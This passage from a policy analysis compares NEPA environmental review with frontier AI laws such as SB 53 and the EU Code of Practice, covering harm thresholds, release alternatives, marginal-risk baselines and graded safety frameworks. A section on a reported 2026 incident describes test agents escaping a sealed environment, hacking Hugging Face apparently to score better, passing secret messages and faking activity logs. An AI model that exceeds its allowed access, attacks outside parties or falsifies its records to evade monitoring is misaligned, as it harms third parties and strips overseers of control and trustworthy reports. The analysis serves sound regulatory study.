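| Forty thefts | Probably outside; no single incident above $1 billion | Must assess, as cyber offence | Outside |
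| Job losses | Outside | Must consider, under economic security | Outside, unless tied to physical effects |
| Emotional dependence | Outside | Must consider, under public mental health | Outside, after *Metropolitan Edison* |
| Electricity use | Outside | Must consider, under the environment | Must study, though perhaps not the power plants' own effects |
| Biased ranking | Outside | Must consider, under non-discrimination | Outside |

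The thefts add up to $1.2 billion, more than the state threshold, and the conduct is on the list. But the thefts must also count as "a single incident", which the statutes do not define. If the agents used the same flaw in the same software forty times, a regulator could call the whole campaign one incident. That would be difficult if they found a different way into each company over twelve months.

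The 1978 NEPA regulations addressed this kind of problem by requiring agencies to consider cumulative impacts, including those of individually minor actions that become significant together. Those regulations are no longer in force, so agencies now depend on their own procedures for assessing such impacts.

The company might study the thefts anyway. Its framework has to describe how it tests whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and a model able to steal $30 million forty times might be able to steal $1 billion once. A test for the larger theft would show much of what the company needs to know about the smaller ones. But tests for weapons, crimes or escape would not reveal job losses or emotional dependence.

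Of the six harms, the state AI laws and NEPA each clearly cover one, and the one NEPA covers is electricity use. The EU Code clearly covers two and leaves the other four to the company's discretion. Only the Office of Technology Assessment had a remit wide enough to study all six.

The two kinds of assessment still differ in the severity of harm they must cover. An impact statement for the bypass has to describe noise, lost farmland and the demolition of thirty houses, all of which fall far below the threshold in a state AI law. Residents can therefore learn about ordinary harms from a NEPA study, while a frontier AI framework need not describe them.

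### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 challenged California's definitions. OpenAI was testing how well agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could hack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents found an unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to do better on the test. Mission Local reports that 700 agents joined the attack.

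The conduct matches at least one part of the definition of catastrophic risk, and probably two. The agents evaded their developer's control, and they carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered. KQED notes that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company.

The attack did not reach the scale of harm in the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena write that it caused limited financial harm and no physical injury. But a catastrophic risk is something that could happen, so the attack can still be evidence of one. A developer that has watched its agents leave a sealed test and enter another company's servers has reason to ask what similar agents could do to an electricity grid. The definition includes risks from developing a model, so it covers risks that arise in testing. It is less clear that the quarterly summaries must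 cover such a test, since they concern risks from "internal use", which the Act does not define.

The duty to report the attack turned on a separate term. A "critical safety incident" in all three states is one of four things:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
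3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three items. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but the third item applies only if someone is injured.

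The fourth has several elements, all of which must be met. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably took place outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, because the test measured hacking on set tasks and, as far as they know, its designers did not anticipate an attack on a real company. They are less sure about deception. When they wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and one could read the events as a system using every available means to solve its task. The last element, increased catastrophic risk, seemed to them the hardest to establish, because there had been so little harm.

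Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. But the best evidence of deception became public later that month, when the research nonprofit METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsified logs look very much like a deceptive technique for getting around monitoring, so the argument for a reportable incident is considerably stronger than when Snow spoke, though a regulator would still have to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased. In a statement to Mission Local, his office kept to a narrow reading, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

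Other definitions would have fit the attack better. An early version of the RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate's website, counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This definition did not require deception or injury. The EU Code's loss-of-control risk does not require injury either. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI about its incidents.

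California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", given what OpenAI knew about its models and testing environment. If a court agreed, a developer could hardly treat a similar escape as unforeseeable in its next assessment. But CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the claims are public nuisance and unfair competition, which come from general law. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

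### Narrow or wide

Lawmakers had reasons to define the harms narrowly. A court can count deaths and dollars, which matters when a violation can cost a company up to $1 million in California. A short list of extreme harms also directs a company's testers to the cases where a mistake would be worst and irreversible. SB 53's findings call for targeted interventions and for avoiding burdens on smaller companies. Other laws may cover other harms. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, notes that most state AI laws and proposals focus on subjects such as bias and discrimination.

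The argument from measurement is weaker for assessments than for penalties. A court counts deaths after an event, but a developer has to estimate the risk beforehand, and a risk of 51 deaths is no easier to estimate than a risk of 40. The harder judgments are about what words such as "material", "meaningful" and "foreseeable" mean, and a numerical threshold doesn't clarify them. A company can rely on those words to leave out a risk, much as a signatory of the EU Code can rely on "specific".

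A high threshold also keeps information from the people who need it. Arnold and Llerena argue that companies should report whatever would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected event, an advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a security failure. They would include theft of a model or loss of control even if nobody was harmed. They say the current definitions require a company to know whether an event involved deception or increased risk before reporting it, when the purpose of a report is to find that out. They accept that narrow categories make sense for burdensome disclosures, but the state laws require little more than a date and a short description, so a wider category would add little work for companies.

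In August, OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53, after lobbying against the bill the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also hinder its competitors. This is a fair objection to adding duties for every developer, but a weaker one against a wider definition that applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

Governor Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Act's yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The Department of Technology therefore has no duty to consider whether to change the definitions of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident" after the attack on Hugging Face.

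## Alternatives to release, and what release is compared with

A developer that has estimated the harm a release could do still needs to compare it with the harm expected under the alternatives, including no release. A five percent chance of disaster looks different if the chance is four percent without the release, or three percent with a more limited one. NEPA requires federal agencies to write this comparison down. No frontier AI law requires developers to do so, although the EU Code, the state laws and developers' own frameworks all contain parts of such a comparison.

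### The alternatives clause in NEPA

Under 42 U.S.C. 4332(2)(C)(iii), an impact statement must describe a reasonable range of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose and need of the proposal. The clause expressly includes a no-action alternative, although the purpose condition, read literally, would exclude it. For example, leaving a town without a bypass does not serve the purpose of building one. The agency must analyse any negative environmental effects of not going ahead.

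Congress originally wrote only "alternatives to the proposed action". The 2023 amendment added that the alternatives must be feasible and serve the action's purpose, and that the agency must analyse the harm of not acting. For the bypass, the agency must consider the lorries that would keep passing the school if the road were not built, as well as the wetland that would survive.

The 1978 regulations called the alternatives section "the heart of the environmental impact statement" because a list of harms on its own changes little when an agency may still choose a harmful project. When the statement compares the harms of several options, readers can see which harms the agency could avoid and what that would require, and the agency has to defend its choice in public. The version in force in April 2024, which CustomsMobile reproduces, required agencies to present the options in comparative form,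 include the option of taking no action, identify any option they preferred and briefly explain why they had dropped others. The statute's clause on alternatives remains in force now that those regulations are gone, though the Act of December 2026 narrowed the comparison.

In practice, "no action" on a new road means not building it, while "no action" on something already under way, such as the management of a national forest, means continuing under the existing plan. The second meaning applies when a developer replaces one model with a better one, because taking no action would mean continuing to sell the old model.

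Courts enforce the clause through a "rule of reason". In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Morton* (1972), a federal appeals court held that the Interior Department had to discuss options outside its own powers, such as lifting limits on oil imports, before selling offshore oil leases. The Supreme Court limited this duty in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), holding that an agency need not study every option anyone can imagine, and that critics who want one studied must explain it well enough for the agency to respond.

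An agency can also narrow the comparison by how it defines the project's purpose. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), an appeals court accepted a statement that compared an airport expansion in Toledo only with doing nothing, because the aviation agency could take the applicant's goals into account. In *Simmons v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), another court rejected a statement on a reservoir in Illinois because the Corps had assumed that a single source must supply two water users and had never studied supplying them separately. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies, so rulings like *Simmons* will probably become rarer.

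### What the AI laws require instead

Article 55 does not mention alternatives to release, and signatories need not discuss them when they give their reasons for proceeding in their Model Reports. The Code mentions withholding a model only as a remedy. Under Measure 4.2, a company that finds the risks unacceptable must act, if necessary by withholding, restricting, or withdrawing the model. A company whose first risk estimate is acceptable never has to consider these options.

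In the text that AGORA reproduces, California's law does not include other ways of releasing the model, or the consequences of not releasing it, among the ten subjects of its framework or the required contents of its transparency report. The same is true of the New York and Illinois laws, and section 4.2 of the 2023 executive order did not require a comparison with such alternatives either.

The AI Office might still learn of options that a signatory rejected. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment, so that they can show the office on request that they followed the Code. If managers debated a three-month delay, the record might show it, but it won't include options that nobody raised.

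### Comparison with an earlier model

Appendix 2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets a signatory skip some duties for a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have gone on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or have passed the full assessment and been covered by a Model Report to the AI Office. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

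The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- the company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk;
- the company knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reason to believe, that the new one is materially riskier.

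Suppose the hospital company trains a smaller, cheaper model that scores slightly below its predecessor on every hacking benchmark. If the other conditions hold, the company can release it without outside evaluators for that risk. This saves the effort of an evaluation that would probably reveal little. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

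The exemption compares a release with an earlier release, never with the option of not releasing the model. A cheap model that is as capable as an expensive one may give many more people the same abilities. A careful company would consider this wider access under the third condition, but the benchmark scores would not show it. A model that went on sale in June 2025 can also serve as the reference, even though nobody ever assessed it under the Code.

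The Code leaves unclear whether a model that used the exemption can become the reference for the next model. If it can, a series of minor gains could add up to a large one without a new full assessment. A company normally cannot use a rival's closed model as the reference, because the company would need all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights.

### Safeguards and staged access

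The Model Report compares the risk with and without safeguards, much as an agency might compare the bypass with and without noise barriers. In the hospital example, this comparison shows how much the risk depends on the filter, but both figures assume that the model is released.

Measure 5.1 of the Code comes closest to listing release options, giving staged access as one of eight example safeguards. A company might start with vetted users, widen access as monitoring results come in, or hold back the downloadable weights at first. Under NEPA these would be alternatives to full release, but the Code requires safeguards to be appropriate to the company's "release and distribution strategy", so the company chooses the strategy first and fits the safeguards to it.

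A signatory that makes a model available to everyone on the first day need not report why it rejected a staged release. It could hardly avoid considering one, though, because the Code lists release strategies among the possible sources of systemic risk.

### Information that is already public

California's definition of catastrophic risk includes its own baseline. It excludes the risk from information that a model provides if people can already get that information, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion covers a model repeating a textbook's paragraph on a toxin, but not one diagnosing why a beginner's own experiment failed, because the textbook has no substantially similar passage.

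The words "other than a foundation model" prevent a developer from citing a rival's chatbot as the public source. The baseline is therefore roughly what people can find in libraries and on the web, excluding AI models. The Act does not specify whether a web page written by a chatbot counts as a separate source, so the baseline is unclear for such pages.

The exclusion covers only information, so a developer cannot use it to dismiss a model's ability to break into networks on its own. To apply it, the developer only has to decide whether the information is already available, and does not have to estimate how much easier the model makes an attack.

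### Marginal risk

Such an estimate would measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that already posed by existing tools and models. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk a generally sensible measure. They also consider it easier to estimate than absolute risk, the total, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them. Their possible baselines include human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

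*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate marginal risk. Analysts take a scenario, such as the attack on the hospitals, and estimate each step without language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert review. They then estimate the same steps with the model and take the difference. This works less well for loss of control, because there is no historical rate of models escaping from their developers.

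*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that the result of the comparison should be an absolute increase rather than a percentage change, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Developers use different baselines, as the thresholds quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) show. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures added harm against a baseline without generative AI. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so Meta's model could stay below them if a rival's model were equally capable.

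*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if the baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that closes a region's hospitals was 2 percent before modern AI, and four models in turn each added half a percentage point. Each developer could truthfully report a small increase in risk over the models already on the market, yet the chance would have doubled to 4 percent. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects justifying the release of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) by comparing it with the company's previous one.

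*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the concept of marginal risk "justifies unacceptable risk-taking". A simple calculation gives the objection some support. If three developers each had an independent 80 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 99.2 percent, compared with 96 percent if there were only two developers. Each developer could therefore correctly claim a marginal risk of only 3.2 percentage points.

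A comparison made at release can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that other people can later modify an open-weight model and weaken its protections. It recommends specifying in advance which changes should trigger a new comparison.

### Competitor clauses

Some developers include the comparison with rivals in their rules on safeguards. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these organisations referred to marginal risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

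In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its capability thresholds and safeguards. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to acknowledge the change publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

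Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It argued that the added risk would be small, and promised to press for US regulation in such a case. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the February 2026 version, Anthropic would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

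Google DeepMind removed one such passage in September 2025, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still marked its framework down for allowing the company to justify deployment by marginal risk relative to competitors.

To use a competitor clause honestly, a company has to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous ability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed a threshold, and it would know less about a rival's model. Lowering safeguards can also raise the total risk because more people then use a poorly protected model, or because attackers combine two models with different strengths.

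Other industries tend to use existing products as a minimum standard. A principle in European transport regulation requires new systems to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

SB 53 does not prohibit competitor clauses. It requires a large developer to follow its published framework, and a clause that permits weaker safeguards is part of that framework. The EU's Code exempts a model from its security measures if a more capable model has freely downloadable weights, but Williams and colleagues consider it unclear whether a signatory could use a similar comparison to relax its safety measures, such as filters.

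### Four options for the invented release

Suppose the hospital company sets out four options for releasing its general assistant, the one with the six possible harms. In a full release, the public gets the version with the filter. With vetted access, only 200 security firms and hospital computing teams get the model. With a three-month delay, the company first tells software makers about the flaws its tests have found. The percentages, all invented, give the chance of an attack that closes a region's hospitals within a year, starting from 4 percent today.

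| Option | Chance if no rival releases a similar model | Chance if a rival does so next month | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 5.0% | 5.2% | Ten million people can use the assistant at once, and any hospital can search its software for flaws |
| Vetted access | 3.5% | 4.4% | Defenders find and repair flaws early; the public gets nothing yet |
| Three-month delay | 4.3% | 4.9% | The public gets the assistant three months later; software makers repair known flaws first |
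| No release | 4.0% | 4.8% | None from this model; users keep the old one |

If the company defines "unlikely" as below 10 percent, all eight percentages count as unlikely, and its criteria allow every option. Its Model Report would record only that the risk of the full release was acceptable. A reader would not learn that vetted access was safer than every other option, including no release, or that a three-month delay would remove most of the risk that the full release adds.

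The table also makes it easier to examine the company's assumptions about rivals. A full release adds one percentage point to the risk if no similar model is coming, but 0.4 points if a rival releases one next month. A company that relied on the second figure would have to explain why it expected the rival's release. Vetted access has the lowest risk in both cases, so its ranking does not depend on the forecast.

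The options also differ in how easily the company can reverse them. It can widen vetted access later, but after a full release it may be hard to withdraw the model from people who rely on it. If it published the weights, it could not take them back. The other possible harms, such as emotional dependence and job losses, depend largely on how many people use the assistant, so a fuller table would need a column for each.

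### Whether benefits count

NEPA requires agencies to develop methods for considering environmental values "along with economic and technical considerations", so officials can weigh, for example, a shorter journey against the loss of a wetland.

The Code's acceptance rules concern only risk. Benefits appear mainly in a recital that encourages safeguards which reduce a danger without unduly limiting useful abilities, for example in medicine. A signatory that wanted to accept more risk because its model might speed up drug discovery would still have to justify the risk itself as acceptable. The Code does not expressly forbid criteria that take benefits into account, but it is unclear whether the AI Office would accept them.

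SB 53's findings call for policy that balances the technology's benefits against its risks, but the findings are guidance for lawmakers, and none of the ten subjects a developer's framework must cover is about benefits. Developers may weigh benefits anyway. Under its framework, Meta considers them when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold, and Google DeepMind's framework refers to balancing safety with innovation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Google DeepMind does not specify a method for doing so. Since the laws do not require companies to document how they weigh benefits against risks, a reader cannot tell how much risk a company accepted in exchange for a benefit, or who receives that benefit.

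### Objections to requiring a comparison

NEPA has long required impact statements to consider taking no action, even for projects whose sponsors want to build, so requiring a company to study not selling its product need not be pointless. The harder problem is who defines the purpose that alternatives must serve. Under NEPA an agency defines it, with some supervision by courts, while a developer would define its own. If the developer chose "a public release in March", neither vetted access nor delay would meet that purpose, and only an outside reviewer could object.

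Developers can also argue that withholding a model achieves nothing if a rival will release a similar one. This may be true, and it belongs in the comparison, just as a highway agency must estimate how traffic on the old road would grow without a bypass. But the forecast can be self-fulfilling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies include the expected risks from their competitors' future models in the comparison, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

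The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing the comparison than to making it. Rivals would like to know that a company had considered a three-month delay, and attackers would like to know what happens if the filter fails. But signatories already confidentially share their plans for the next six months with the AI Office, and the state laws allow redactions.

The figures would also be partly guesswork. NEPA deals with this by limiting the comparison to a reasonable range of feasible options, and four options for one release would not be excessive. Comparing options can be easier than judging one alone. If the company has overestimated the skill of ordinary criminals, the percentages in every row will probably be too high, but the options may still rank in the same order. But the company has every reason to exaggerate the benefits, and nobody outside it has to check them. Its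 comparison could therefore become an argument for the release it had already planned.

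## What developers have published under these duties

Frontier AI laws let companies decide much of what goes into their frameworks and system cards, so how much an outsider can learn depends on what each company includes. Two teams have graded these documents since the end of 2025. One looked only at the frameworks, while the other also considered how companies test their models.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

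Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* in December 2025. They studied the twelve companies that had kept a commitment from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework. The group includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as companies further from the frontier, such as Cohere and Naver.

The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A company could score from 0 to 100 percent on each, with 0 meaning that its framework did not mention the subject. A firm commitment ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). One criterion is whether the company defines the most risk it is willing to accept, such as a less than 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in damage.

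The criteria fall into four groups, which count equally towards the total:

| Group | Median score | Score with every leading practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 percent. The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. That score is 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could apparently improve a good deal by adopting commitments that others have already made. But 54 percent may be too high. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. The researchers suggest that such companies may find ambitious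 promises easier to publish because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

The frameworks were weakest on the parts that matter most for a prospective assessment. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios of how harm could occur, and no company gave the probability or severity of its scenarios. Nine companies scored zero on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining acceptable risk in terms an outsider could check. They did better on procedure, with ten scoring at least 50 percent for their rules on deciding whether to develop or release a model.

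The researchers also found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", even for a step as serious as pausing development. Suppose the company from the hospital example had written that it "may consider" delaying a release if its model reached tier 2. If the model then reached tier 2, the company could release it on schedule or wait a year without breaking its commitment.

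Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some of their wording. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards. In August it wrote only that it "may" give vetted testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had illustrated one of its thresholds, for models that speed up AI research, with the example of doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024. Its September 2025 version refers to "historical rates" and gives no figure. The researchers accept that a company may have learned that an earlier commitment was badly designed. But neither company explained these changes clearly, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies were correcting a bad design or backing away from their commitments.

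The scores have limits. Three of the study's six authors also co-wrote the risk management framework that its criteria come from. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped the technology company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 percent. A March 2026 revision of the study still scores Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The researchers also graded only what companies had promised in their frameworks, so a company may manage risk better than its score suggests, or score well and ignore its framework.

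### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers public documents and company survey answers up to 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The overall grades are a poor measure of the legal documents because they also cover subjects such as military contracts and user privacy. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Two of the six areas relate more closely to the laws. In one, the experts graded the frameworks, and in the other, they graded how companies had assessed the risks of their current flagship models. The table compares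 these grades with SaferAI's scores for the five companies that received both.

| Developer | SaferAI score for framework | Index grade for framework | Index grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | D- |

The rankings are similar, but they only partly confirm each other, because the index used SaferAI's indicators for frameworks and drew on its evidence, although the institute's own experts decided the grades. The experts also read Anthropic's new policy, which SaferAI had not scored. They ranked it first for detail, but one wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

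Many of the criticisms are also the same. The experts found that companies rarely set thresholds in numbers, so the public cannot tell what evidence would lead a company to strengthen its safeguards.

### The four summaries in practice

California requires four summaries, which cover a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of third-party evaluators, and the other steps the developer took under its framework. The Future of Life Institute gave its experts the state laws only as background, so a low grade does not mean that a company broke the law. The experts' findings still show what a reader can expect from each summary and what a company can leave out.

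Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind document their assessments best. They test versions of their models that do not refuse dangerous requests, and they give the models extra software tools to bring out their abilities. Two experts thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks, and another praised Anthropic's tests of whether a model can do AI research on its own or scheme against its developers. Meta left out tests for manipulation, an omission that matters under the EU Code but not under California's narrower definition of risk.

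No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the experts graded. In these trials, some volunteers attempt a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with the model's help and others attempt it without. A trial would be the most direct evidence of whether a model gives the expert-level help with weapons that the state laws cover. Without one, a developer has to use the model's own test scores to infer how much it would help a beginner.

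The summary of results is hard to interpret without a clear threshold. If a company reports that its model "did not reach" a level defined only as "significant" help to an attacker, a reader cannot check that conclusion even if the model card lists every score. The experts also found that Google DeepMind's model cards give less detail than those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

The summary of third-party involvement can omit the most. The Act requires a developer to state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but not who paid them, what they could publish or when they worked. The index found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay outside testers, and other companies disclose little about their testers' independence. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to internal use, indicating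 that the testing was not complete until "after some period of broad internal use". A card could truthfully describe such testing as taking place before release without revealing that staff were already using the model widely.

The last summary depends on how precise the framework is, because a reader can check the card for a specific test the company promised but cannot tell whether it skipped a step described only as "appropriate." The experts found this problem was worst at xAI, where no procedure links a breached threshold to the decision to release a model.

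For all these findings, the institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful because it could not verify them. The experts could notice that a test was missing, but not that a company had reported one wrongly.

### Model Reports and their public summaries

The EU's Model Reports should contain much of what system cards omit, but the full versions go only to the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A Model Report summary describes the risk assessment results and safeguards at a high level. It need not include scores, and signatories need not publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". The Code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the company initially decides.

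It is unclear whether any signatory has published a summary under this measure. The Future of Life Institute's list of evidence for its index includes system cards, research papers, policy documents, blog posts and survey answers, but not Model Reports. A company that publishes a system card for a model could argue that a separate summary is unnecessary.

This secrecy makes public grades less reliable for companies that write mainly for the EU. Mistral, a French company, came last in the index, partly because it has not published a framework. Yet it has signed the Code, so if it has a model with systemic risk, it should have sent a framework to the AI Office. Public graders would have no way to judge that document. The institute calls the result "European dissonance" because Europe is a leading regulator but its best-known developer has the lowest score. Another possible explanation is that,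 under European law, frameworks go to the AI Office but do not have to be published.

### Late and missing documents before the laws

Before 2026, a developer in the United States could release a model first and document it later, or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card some weeks later. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the model's hacking abilities exceeded thresholds in the draft of xAI's framework. xAI published the final version in August without those thresholds.

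If Grok 4's training passed 10^26 operations, releasing it without a transparency report would now violate SB 53. xAI could still remove the thresholds afterwards if it published a justification.

Some older documents were on time but very short. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases, describes the model cards that Mistral published for its Mixtral models from late 2023 as benchmark scores with little about safety testing. The dataset wrongly labels this a violation of SB 53. The Act did not yet exist, and the passage quoted as the rule is a legislative finding, which imposes no duty.

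Frameworks were also late. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish them before the Paris summit in February 2025. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies that had published one. SaferAI later found twelve, and named six signatories that had not, including Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

It is harder to tell whether timing has improved since January 2026, because neither grading compares the dates of system cards with the dates of releases. The incentive has changed for large developers, since California can now penalize them for a missing report, but that does not establish how regulators treat late or incomplete ones.

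### What the laws changed

Most of the documents the laws require predate the laws. Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, and according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Meta, xAI and others had followed by the time Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. METR lists elements that these voluntary frameworks share, such as set times for testing, internal and external oversight, and regular updates. California's ten subjects overlap with much of that list.

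This was partly deliberate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while more modest ones that matched industry practice had become law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a developer whose system cards already gave the required information would count as compliant, so the Act changed little in its next card.

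The laws seem to have had some effect on frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as the American and European deadlines approached. But the companies' models became much more capable over the same months, which would have given them reason to write more even without the laws.

In December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its older, voluntary policy. The title and date suggest that it was a response to the law. SaferAI still graded the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. If other companies also publish separate compliance documents, the law may add documents that are less comprehensive than the ones outsiders find most useful. A company might also prefer this arrangement because it could argue that SB 53 binds it only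 to the less comprehensive document.

The laws did not prevent companies from weakening their frameworks. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains Anthropic's main argument that the level of catastrophic risk depends on every frontier developer, so one that slows down alone may fall behind.

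Some disclosure still goes beyond what the laws require. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a redacted risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. The state laws do not require a separate public report of this kind, so Anthropic could stop publishing such reports unless its framework under those laws commits it to continue.

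## Who decides whether an assessment is good enough

The researchers who graded frameworks and system cards could point out a missing test but could not make a company run it. By contrast, a judge can reject an agency's study under NEPA, and the EU's AI Office can question a developer's account of its own risks and examine the model. In the three US states, officials and auditors mostly check whether a company has done what it promised in its framework.

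### Agencies, commenters and judges under NEPA

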